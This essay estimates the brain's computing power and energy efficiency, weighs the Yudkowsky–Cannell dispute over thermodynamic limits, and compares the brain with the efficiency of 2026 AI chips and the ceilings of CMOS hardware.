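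The *limit method* uses the Landauer limit to put an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to imitate the brain. If the brain erases at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and each FLOP needed to imitate it corresponds to at least one erasure, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s must be enough. The second assumption is the weak point, because a physical process can erase very few bits and still take many FLOPs to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that the true requirement exceeds its bounds.

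The *communication method* estimates the brain's computing capacity from its signal traffic. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that signals cross between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections in the brain each second. A small sample of computers had about 600 FLOP of capacity for each such crossing. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. The method is appealing because the brain devotes so much of its resources to communication, but there is no particular reason to expect its ratio of arithmetic to traffic to match a supercomputer's. Carlsmith had not vetted these figures and relies little on them.

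Overall, he finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These are his personal judgments, and he says neuroscience has no consensus on the matter.

### Why the figure could be much higher, or lower

The mechanistic range depends on counting computation per spike. A model that had to update every synapse, active or inactive, a thousand times a second would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update.

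Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models of them. They receive most of their inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, which can combine signals before passing them on. In a 2020 study that Carlsmith discusses, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. This took a network with seven layers, which required about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor in the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

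This is the best evidence for a very high figure, but it doesn't show that the brain's abilities need that much computation. A smaller network might predict the neuron equally well, and the researchers were trying to match individual spikes to the millisecond, which thinking may not require. Besides, even if predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, that doesn't mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does.

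The mechanistic method may overestimate the brain's computation, because it would greatly overestimate a chip's. Nvidia's V100 processor has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but it delivers about 10¹⁴. Counting synapses could lead to a similar overestimate if the brain's useful operations happen at a higher level than individual synapses. Some evidence suggests they do. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity.

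Carlsmith is sceptical of lowering the estimate further by leaving out the cerebellum, which has about 80% of the brain's neurons. A few people live without a cerebellum, but they usually have impairments, and the estimate is meant to cover everything a brain can do.

Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures stronger overall. That seems right for the question he asks, since any way of doing the tasks with less computation lowers the figure. But his confidence rests partly on experts who may have been unusually sympathetic to simple models, and the field's record is a reason for caution. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but by the time of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

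Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. The dendrite study's published 2021 version still needed five to eight layers. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* estimates far higher requirements by scaling up from detailed simulations of brain tissue, but these simulations reproduce a lot of biology that may not affect what the brain can do.

### From operations to operations per joule

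Dividing Carlsmith's central figure by the brain's power gives its energy efficiency:

*10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule*

| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | FLOP per joule at 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

A *brain-equivalent* is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of computing power, the estimate in the middle row. The brain's actual computing power could be about 100 times lower or higher, so the brain could be either less or more efficient than AI hardware, which Sharma puts at 10¹² FLOP per joule under real workloads. The brain would be half as efficient as that at the low end of the range and 5,000 times as efficient at the high end.

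The choice of wattage matters less. Using 12 watts instead of 20 raises the central figure to about 8 × 10¹³. Using Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts would raise it to 10¹⁶, but that divides the whole brain's computation by a small fraction of the cortex's power. It would also make any comparison with chips unfair, because their power ratings include moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much, so counting only the additions would make chips look far more efficient too.

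### What the yardstick leaves out

A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may still be unable to do a brain's work, because it also needs enough memory and bandwidth, the rate at which data can move. Carlsmith assumes it has enough of both, but in practice they often run out first. When Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step. A brain avoids much of the data movement between memory and processor because it stores memories in the same synapses that process its signals.

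The brain-equivalent also measures the computation needed to run a mind, which is far less than the computation needed to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture but took a billion times as much to train. A brain learns while it runs, on the same 20 watts. Over 30 years it uses about 5 megawatt-hours, whereas training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. The comparison somewhat favors the brain, since evolution had already shaped it before birth and GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in 30 years.

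Finally, FLOP per joule doesn't measure how well a system uses its operations. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* attributes part of the brain's energy advantage to its algorithms, in particular to circuits that process sequences efficiently by feeding their output back into themselves. If one system needs a tenth of the operations that another needs for the same task, it gets ten times as much done per joule at the same FLOP per joule. Carlsmith's estimate assumes software good enough to match the brain with the estimated amount of computation. Skipping unnecessary operations also matters. At one spike a second, a synapse is idle for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so hardware that performed a multiplication every millisecond, even when the input was zero, would do a thousand times the work for the same result.

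## Is the brain already close to the thermodynamic limit?

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, the brain achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. A machine at the Landauer limit that erased 10 bits per operation would achieve about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, roughly 700,000 times as much. By this comparison the brain looks very wasteful, and Yudkowsky has said that it is. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, thinks the brain comes within about a factor of ten of the best that any machine of its kind and size could do. Their estimates differ by nearly five orders of magnitude, mostly because they compare the brain with different limits.

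### Yudkowsky's estimate

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that engineers could in principle build an AI that computes much more efficiently than a human brain, partly because biology wastes energy. His example was that a neuron must pump thousands of ions back across every part of its membrane after a spike. He estimated that, as a result, the brain's computation is about half a million times (5.7 orders of magnitude) less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature.

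For contrast, he pointed to ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution. Day reports in *The Efficiency of Tandem Molecular Machines* that one of its two components can run at nearly 100% efficiency on its own, though coupled machines of this sort trade some efficiency for speed.

A rough calculation gives a number close to Yudkowsky's. A typical synaptic signal lets about 100,000 ions through the receiving cell's membrane. The sodium pump expels three ions for each ATP molecule it uses, so reversing the flow takes about 33,000 ATP, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is nearly a million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is therefore about right if a synaptic signal does one or two bits' worth of work, but much too high if it does thousands.

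Yudkowsky repeated the objection in 2023, in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and the cell must then take them back up. Because each of these steps is irreversible, he couldn't see how the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit.

### Cannell's estimate

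In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) accepts that each signal moves a great many particles, but he thinks the brain needs nearly all of them. He estimates that the brain's wiring must use at least about 1 watt and its synapses at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

Cannell is interested in the question because it affects AI forecasts. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could keep improving long after AI matched the brain, perhaps very quickly. If the brain is near those limits, matching it uses up most of the available improvement. He also infers that efficient AI would have to be brain-like.

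The qualifier "for its size" matters because a smaller brain with shorter wires would use less energy. Cannell estimates that the brain is within a few orders of magnitude of the limit if its size can vary, but he thinks cooling is an obstacle to shrinking it. A brain a tenth as wide would have to lose the same heat through a hundredth of the surface, and it would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could lose heat only by radiation. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, a reader objected that a fluid can carry heat from a small processor to a large cooling surface. The objection seems right, since blood already does this for the brain.

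Cannell's minimum depends on three claims about how much energy a reliable bit, a wire and a multiplication each need. A writer who goes by DaemonicSigil answered all three in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

### A reliable bit

Physicists measure energies this small in *electronvolts* (eV). One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 eV. Both writers round this to 0.02 eV.

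Cannell's point is that a bit held in place by so little energy is useless. A device stores a bit by keeping an energy barrier between its 0 state and its 1 state. Random thermal motion sometimes carries it over the barrier, and in the simplest model the chance of an error is

*error probability ≈ e^(−E/kT)*

where *E* is the height of the barrier. At 300 kelvin, *kT* is 0.026 eV. A barrier of 0.018 eV fails half the time, which makes the stored bit no better than a coin toss. At 0.1 eV it fails about once in 50 times, and at 1 eV about once in 10¹⁷. A graphics processor has around 10¹⁰ transistors that can each switch 10⁹ times a second, so it needs at least the reliability that 1 eV provides. Cannell therefore uses 1 eV as the minimum for a reliable digital bit, about 50 times the Landauer limit.

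DaemonicSigil replies that only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat, however high the barrier is. A device can lower the barrier slowly, tip the system into the 0 state and raise the barrier again, recovering most of the work it put in. The engineer Michael Frank makes the same point later in the paper that Cannell cites for the higher figure. Physicists have also built special-purpose devices that come close to the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), notes of conversations with a physicist at NTT Research.

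Cannell answered in the comments that no ordinary computer recovers this energy, and that chips and neurons both turn all of their signal energy into heat. This is correct, and it makes 1 eV a reasonable minimum for conventional digital hardware. But thermodynamics would permit a machine that turns less energy into heat.

### A wire

Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. Each tile passes the bit to the next, and he assumes each handover loses at least the energy of one bit. At 1 eV per nanometre, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules). At a tenth of the voltage, with error correction to make up for the noise, it takes about 10 femtojoules.

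These figures are close to what real chips use. Applied to the brain, the higher figure gives about 1 watt, assuming a billion metres of axons and dendrites with each metre carrying 10 bits a second. Levy and Calvert separately estimate 3.5 watts for communication in the cortex, which is only a few times as much.

DaemonicSigil replies that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, because it doesn't erase the bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it in motion. Light in an optical fibre and current in a superconductor also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell had already allowed for both, but he thinks optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip, because light has about a thousand times the wavelength of the electrons. He considers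 superconductors even less practical.

So far this is the same disagreement between what physics permits and what engineers can build, but ordinary metal wires also pose a problem for Cannell's figure. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a calculation by a contributor called spxtr for a 100-metre rigid coaxial cable. Given a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz, the cable loses about nine-tenths of the power as heat but can still deliver about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below the lower of Cannell's two figures. Adding ten or a hundred times as much noise barely changes the result.

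Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, explained in the same discussion why the tile picture fails. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. No tile holds an old bit that would have to be erased to make way for a new one, so Landauer's principle doesn't apply to each tile separately.

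Cannell's best defence is that his model predicts the *capacitance* of a metal wire, the charge it takes up per volt, to within a small factor, which he considers too close to be a coincidence. Conventional chips lose energy by charging and discharging their wires, but that loss is proportional to the square of the voltage. With Cannell's capacitance of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, the loss is 65 femtojoules per millimetre at 1 volt, which roughly matches the tile model. At 0.1 volts, it drops to 0.65 femtojoules per millimetre, whereas the tile model gives about 10. The match therefore seems to hold only near the voltage that chips happen to use.

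The coaxial cable is a couple of centimetres thick, so a billion metres of it wouldn't fit into a skull. Thin wires packed close together lose much more energy, and spxtr attributes the usual 10 to 100 femtojoules to engineering constraints of this kind. Cannell's number may be a fair guide to how much energy dense wiring tends to use, but he hasn't shown that it is a physical minimum.

### A multiplication

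When a spike arrives at a synapse, its effect on the receiving cell depends on the synapse's strength. Cannell treats this as an analog multiplication, with the number of ions that flow representing the product. Ions cross at random, so if the average number is *N*, the actual number varies by about √*N*, and the synapse can signal only about √*N* distinguishable levels. Eight bits of precision, or 256 levels, therefore requires about 256² ≈ 65,000 ions. Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000.

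This is close to the number of ions that flow in practice. His answer to Yudkowsky is that the particles that look redundant make the signal precise. At the low voltages neurons use, 100,000 of them take about 6,000 eV per multiplication, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would need 0.1 to 1 watts.

DaemonicSigil points out that physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analog. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital device that multiplied them and erased both would have to lose at most 16 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the noise in a synapse is itself useful, the brain could take it from its surroundings, and absorbing random bits lowers the energy a computation needs.

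An ordinary digital multiplier would use much more than 0.32 eV. A simple 8-bit circuit might erase about 300 bits while multiplying. At 1 eV per bit, it would use 300 eV, and Cannell's tenfold allowance for wiring raises this to 3,000 eV, only half his figure for a synapse. He also argues that a synapse does more than multiply, since it stores its own strength and adjusts it as the brain learns. He estimates that doing all this digitally would take at least 10,000 to 100,000 transistors. So his claim that synapses are efficient 8-bit multipliers is fairly plausible if they are compared only with hardware that loses all its signal energy.

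However, this minimum depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits. Because the number of ions grows with the square of the number of levels, removing one bit of precision cuts the number of ions by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. At 5 bits, the minimum would be 64 times lower, under 100 eV. But he argues that the most precise synapses dominate the total energy and that artificial networks seem to need between 5 and 8 bits to learn well. Results from artificial networks are indirect evidence about brains, and they didn't persuade Yudkowsky.

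### What the word "conventional" settles

In his replies to DaemonicSigil, Cannell said his claim concerned only conventional computing, which erases information and loses its signal energy as heat. When a commenter objected that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" suggests a much stronger claim, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and that he had sometimes left out the qualifier.

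This settles the argument about reliable bits, because both sides agree that a machine could physically recover the energy and that today's machines don't. It only partly settles the argument about wires, because a coaxial cable is conventional and still falls below Cannell's minimum. For multiplication, the qualifier removes most of the 20,000-fold gap but leaves open how precise a synapse needs to be.

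Yudkowsky's figure and Cannell's needn't contradict each other. The Landauer limit applies to any machine that erases information, even one that recovers the energy in its signals. Conventional machines don't recover that energy, so even the best of them would use more than the Landauer limit. The brain could therefore be almost six orders of magnitude less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, but only one or two less efficient than the best conventional hardware. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell insists that Yudkowsky must also have meant conventional hardware, because he blamed the brain's inefficiency on pumping ions and never mentioned reversible computing. But Yudkowsky wrote "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature", which most naturally means the Landauer limit.

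DaemonicSigil also argues that if the brain were the most efficient computer anyone could build, as Cannell claims, this would be because engineering limits are much tighter than thermodynamic ones. Engineering limits are less certain to hold. Cannell's case would fail if someone found a practical way to use superconducting wires or invented another kind of low-loss connection.

Part of the dispute is about algorithms rather than hardware. Cannell asks how little energy a machine could use to perform the operations that synapses perform, while his critics ask how little it could use to think, which might take far fewer operations. One commenter noted that engineers can often remove many of the connections in a large artificial network without much changing what it does, and expected the same of brains. Cannell replied that the same is true of a badly written program on a graphics processor,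 yet everyone still rates the processor by the operations it can perform. That is a fair way to judge hardware, but it doesn't show that nothing could do a brain's job on much less energy. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* treats the idea that the brain already runs the most efficient possible algorithm for general intelligence as hardly worth considering.

### What physicists and the contest judge concluded

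Carlsmith asked physicists about the brain and the Landauer limit while preparing his report on the brain's computing power. Riedel thought it "very unlikely" that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, and Open Philanthropy's notes record his reasons. Most of what happens in a brain, such as the upkeep of its cells, produces entropy without computing anything. The nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than the few bits in the message require, apparently because such a complicated system needs redundancy. Some biological systems use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Riedel added that human engineers haven't come remotely close to the limit with any useful, scalable computer, and if the problem is that hard, evolution probably hasn't solved it either.

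David Wolpert also expected neurons to be very far from the limit, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins by reading genetic instructions, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's bound, according to his own research. He thought neurons were much less efficient than that but said he didn't know. He also thought the brain's huge energy use gives some reason to presume that evolution has optimised it heavily. He warned that applying Landauer's principle properly to the brain would take a large research project. The brain constantly receives new inputs, runs many computations at once and contains long-range correlations between its bits, and the simple formula doesn't account for any of these.

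These are informed expectations; neither man had measured anything in neurons. Levy and Calvert did estimate the gap, at about eight orders of magnitude, which is even larger than Yudkowsky's. But they credit each neuron in the cortex with only about 20 bits of computation a second, and counting the work of its thousands of synapses would give a far higher figure.

The contest to check Cannell's analysis drew over 100 comments. The organiser had promised to reward serious engagement with the technical claims and not to rule on who was right. In July 2023, DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil each received $150. All four had challenged Cannell or pressed him on the disputed points. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, was now "much more skeptical" of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's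 remarks on the design of brains and computers sensible. This was not expert review, but the specific objections to the tile model rest on standard electronics and look sound.

### A preprint that puts the brain at 1.26 times the limit

A much stronger claim than Cannell's comes from Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They model the brain as a hierarchy of small spherical groups of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of activity. From this model they calculate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They assume that each operation erases 128 bits, and at body temperature the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the least power the brain could run on is

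*6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ = 2.37 watts*

One estimate puts the brain's actual power for computing and communicating at about 3 watts, which is 1.26 times the minimum and would make the brain 79% efficient.

The multiplication is correct, but the operation count is not believable. Ma and Guo derive it from an estimate that the brain can store 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes. They get that estimate by counting the distinct moments at which a neuron could fire, assuming the brain can distinguish moments one Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) apart. But neurons work on a scale of milliseconds, and the simulations in the same paper advance in steps of a hundredth of a millisecond, about 10³⁸ times the Planck time.

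Ma and Guo's other estimates give very different results. Their "conservative" storage figure of 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes is based on the same assumption about time but simpler connections between groups of neurons. With this figure, the same formulas put the brain about 1,100 times above the limit. They also estimate the operation count from spikes, and get up to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by assuming that all 86 billion neurons fire up to 2,000 times a second. If the neurons instead fire once a second on average, the top of Carlsmith's range, and have 5,000 synapses each, the same method gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain is then about 18,000 times above the limit, even with 128 erasures per operation.

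That number of erasures is also too high. The figure of 128 comes from two 64-bit inputs, the precision of scientific computing, but even Cannell credits synapses with no more than about 8 bits. Replacing 128 with 10 would by itself raise the ratio from 1.26 to 16. Ma and Guo present the brain's closeness to the limit as support for their model, but a model that greatly overcounts operations will make any device appear close to its Landauer limit. If their count were 30% higher, the brain would appear to use less energy than the limit allows.

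### The brain's headroom

The table assumes the brain uses 20 watts, except in the last row, which uses Ma and Guo's figure of 3 watts. The first three rows use the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin with 10 erasures per FLOP, and differ only in their estimates of how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain.

| Assumptions | Headroom | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 10¹³ FLOP/s | 70 million | 7.8 |
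| Landauer limit, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 700,000 | 5.8 |
| Landauer limit, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 7,000 | 3.8 |
| 1 eV lost per erasure, 10 erasures per FLOP, no losses in wires, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 12,000 | 4.1 |
| Cannell's minimum for wires and 8-bit analog synapses (about 2 watts) | 10 | 1.0 |
| Ma and Guo | 1.26 | 0.1 |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is very close to the second row. The agreement is partly luck, since the range around that row spans four orders of magnitude, but his figure is a reasonable central estimate of the distance to the Landauer limit. The brain would be within a factor of ten of that limit only if matching the brain took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 700 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

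Reliable switching at 1 eV removes only 1.7 of the 5.8 orders of magnitude. Cannell reduces the remaining 4.1 to 1.0 by adding his minimum for wires, which is probably not a true physical limit, and by requiring each operation to be an 8-bit analog multiplication. His row is best read as an estimate for hardware built much like a brain. The rows based on the Landauer limit are suited to estimating what any machine that erases information could do, regardless of how the brain works.

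## How efficient are today's chips, and how far can hardware improve?

Manufacturers report that the leading AI chips of 2026 perform 1.1 × 10¹³ to 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule at 4-bit precision, the lowest they support. In real use, the chips deliver closer to 10¹². Chips of the same basic kind could probably become a few hundred times more efficient. Going further would take a different kind of hardware, and the alternatives are at a much earlier stage of development.

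### What the specifications give

An operation takes more energy when its numbers have more bits. Schoolbook multiplication, for example, takes 256 one-bit products for two 16-bit numbers but only 16 for two 4-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic well, so chipmakers have added faster and faster circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. A fair comparison between chips therefore has to use the same precision for each.

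The usual reference point is NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022. It performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second using 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. For its successor, Blackwell, NVIDIA lists 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits and 10 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, using up to 1,200 watts.

NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, went into full production in 2026. NVIDIA rates it at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. It rates the power of a whole rack, which holds 72 Rubin chips, 36 ordinary processors and the network that connects them, at 227 kilowatts. That is about 3.2 kilowatts for each Rubin chip and its share of the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2.3 kilowatts for the chip alone, up from an earlier 1.8.

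NVIDIA's competitors have reached similar figures. AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 and rates it slightly above Rubin at each of these precisions. AMD hasn't disclosed the chip's power, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026), but a full rack uses more than 245 kilowatts. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a smaller chip for running finished models that performs over 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second on 750 watts. heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists the chip's exact rates but gives an estimated power of 880 watts, which would lower its efficiency by about 15%.

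The table divides each rate by the power, in units of 10¹² FLOP per joule.

| Chip | Power counted | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | chip, 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 | not supported |
| Blackwell | chip, 1,200 W | – | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Maia 200 | chip, 750 W | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Rubin | chip, 2,300 W (press report) | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Rubin | rack of 72, 227 kW | 1.3 | 5.6 | 11 |
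| MI455X | rack of 72, at least 245 kW | at most 1.5 | at most 5.9 | at most 12 |

These are all *dense* rates, which count only multiplications the chip carries out. Manufacturers also quote *sparse* rates, which include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Rubin's sparse 4-bit rate is 50 × 10¹⁵, over 40% higher than its dense one.

Efficiency figures for whole sites need similar care. NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips and 1.4 × 10²¹ dense 4-bit operations a second, which works out at 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule. But 40,000 chips fill about 556 racks, which would draw 126 megawatts at 227 kilowatts each. Software keeps the site within 100 megawatts by limiting the chips' power and shifting it to where it's needed, so the chips can't all run at full power at once.

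Sharma's table is a convenient summary of chip efficiencies, but its figures for Blackwell's B200 are more than twice as high as they should be. It lists about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule for sparse 8-bit work and 4 × 10¹³ for sparse 4-bit work, whereas NVIDIA's ratings give 8.3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹³ at 1,200 watts. (At 1,000 watts, the power Sharma assumes, the table's figures are exactly twice as high as NVIDIA's.) The error affects Sharma's conclusion that Rubin is no more efficient per chip than Blackwell. With the corrected figures, Rubin is about 1.8 times as efficient at dense 4-bit arithmetic.

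### The trend since 2022

Between 2022 and 2026, the efficiency of NVIDIA's chips rose by only about a fifth at 16 bits, from 1.4 to 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, but 2.6-fold at 8 bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years since. Four years at the slower pace would bring a 2.8-fold gain, which NVIDIA nearly matched at 8 bits. The company seems to have put most of its effort into low-precision arithmetic at the expense of 16-bit.

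Companies often claim much faster progress. AMD says its 2026 racks are four times as energy-efficient as its 2024 platform (Tom's Hardware, *AMD claims its 2026 rack-scale AI solution is 4X more energy efficient*). NVIDIA projects that a Rubin rack will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack when running one language model. Rubin's arithmetic is less than twice as efficient as Blackwell's, so most of that gain, if customers see it, must come from faster memory, better communication between chips and improved software. Such gains bring chips closer to their peak efficiency but don't raise the peak.

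### Why real workloads fall short of the peak

A manufacturer's rating assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy at every tick of the clock. In practice the units spend much of their time waiting for data, and moving the data uses energy too. Ho and colleagues collected rough figures for recent chips, in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

- one 16-bit operation: about 150
- sending one bit across the chip: 600
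- reading one bit from main memory: about 5,000
- sending one bit to another chip: 1,000 to 10,000

Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80,000 femtojoules, over 500 times as much energy as the operation that uses it. Chips stay efficient by reading a number once and using it hundreds of times. Even so, an H100 running at its peak uses about 700 femtojoules per operation, and by these figures only a fifth of that goes into the arithmetic.

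Some tasks offer little reuse. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token requires a pass through the model's weights. NVIDIA describes the speed of this phase as fundamentally a matter of memory. A Rubin chip reads about 20 terabytes a second. One byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so with a single user the chip performs

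*20 × 10¹² bytes per second × 4 FLOP per byte = 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s*

That is about 0.2% of its 4-bit peak. Operators raise this share by batching, which means serving many users at once so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. Keeping the arithmetic units fully busy would require more than 400 users per chip. Batching is limited because the chip must also read stored data about each user's conversation separately.

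A rough calculation gives the efficiency of a whole site. Suppose a Rubin rack does 8-bit work with its arithmetic units busy 30% of the time, and the building uses 1.3 joules for every joule that reaches the computers, Sharma's allowance for cooling and power conversion. Then

*5.6 × 10¹² × 0.3 ÷ 1.3 = 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule*

The same assumptions give about 3 × 10¹¹ at 16 bits and 2.6 × 10¹² at 4 bits. The 30% is only a plausible round number, and a rack waiting for data draws less than its full 227 kilowatts, which would raise all three results. So 10¹² is a sensible figure for sustained efficiency in 2026, probably right to within a factor of about three. It agrees with the value Sharma adopted, and Sharma's error about the B200 doesn't affect this estimate.

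### Chips and the brain today

At a sustained 10¹² FLOP per joule, a chip needs 1,000 watts to do one brain-equivalent of computing, fifty times the brain's 20 watts. Sustained efficiency is the right basis for comparison because the brain's 20 watts also cover its communication, memory and idle time. Using the peak 4-bit rating would reduce the brain's advantage to about a factor of three, but would overstate the chip's efficiency.

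Sharma estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than today's chips, and says that a decade of hardware progress hasn't changed which is ahead. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, because Sharma's lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is in the middle of Carlsmith's range. The brain is probably still more efficient, but if its computing power is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, chips are already ahead.

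### A ceiling for conventional chips

Nearly all present chips use CMOS, a technology in which transistors store bits as electric charge and release the energy as heat when they switch. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could ever become. This is the Epoch AI estimate behind Forethought's figure of a 200-fold improvement. The model adds the energy that transistors use to the energy that the wires between them use:

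*energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²*

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| *N*, switches per 4-bit operation, with one wire charged for each | 30 to 3,000 |
| *C*, capacitance of a wire per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| *L*, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

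**Energy per switch.** Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy for reliability, then widen the range to include earlier published estimates. They give *kT* ln 2 as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, but that is the value of *kT*, and *kT* ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error hardly matters because the earlier estimates set the final range. Cannell's minimum for a reliable bit, 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), is almost exactly in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

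**Switches per operation.** A published design for a 4-bit multiplier needs 368 transistors: 96 for its AND gates and 272 for the adders that combine their outputs. Ho and colleagues lower this to 300 for a well-optimised circuit. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each clock tick, which gives the low estimate of 30 switches. The high estimate of 3,000 assumes that every transistor switches and that there are ten times as many, to include the circuits that direct the arithmetic.

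The H100's transistor count supports that tenfold allowance. The chip's 80 billion transistors perform about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or one per 148,000 transistors. A bare 16-bit multiplier should need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many as the multiplications require.

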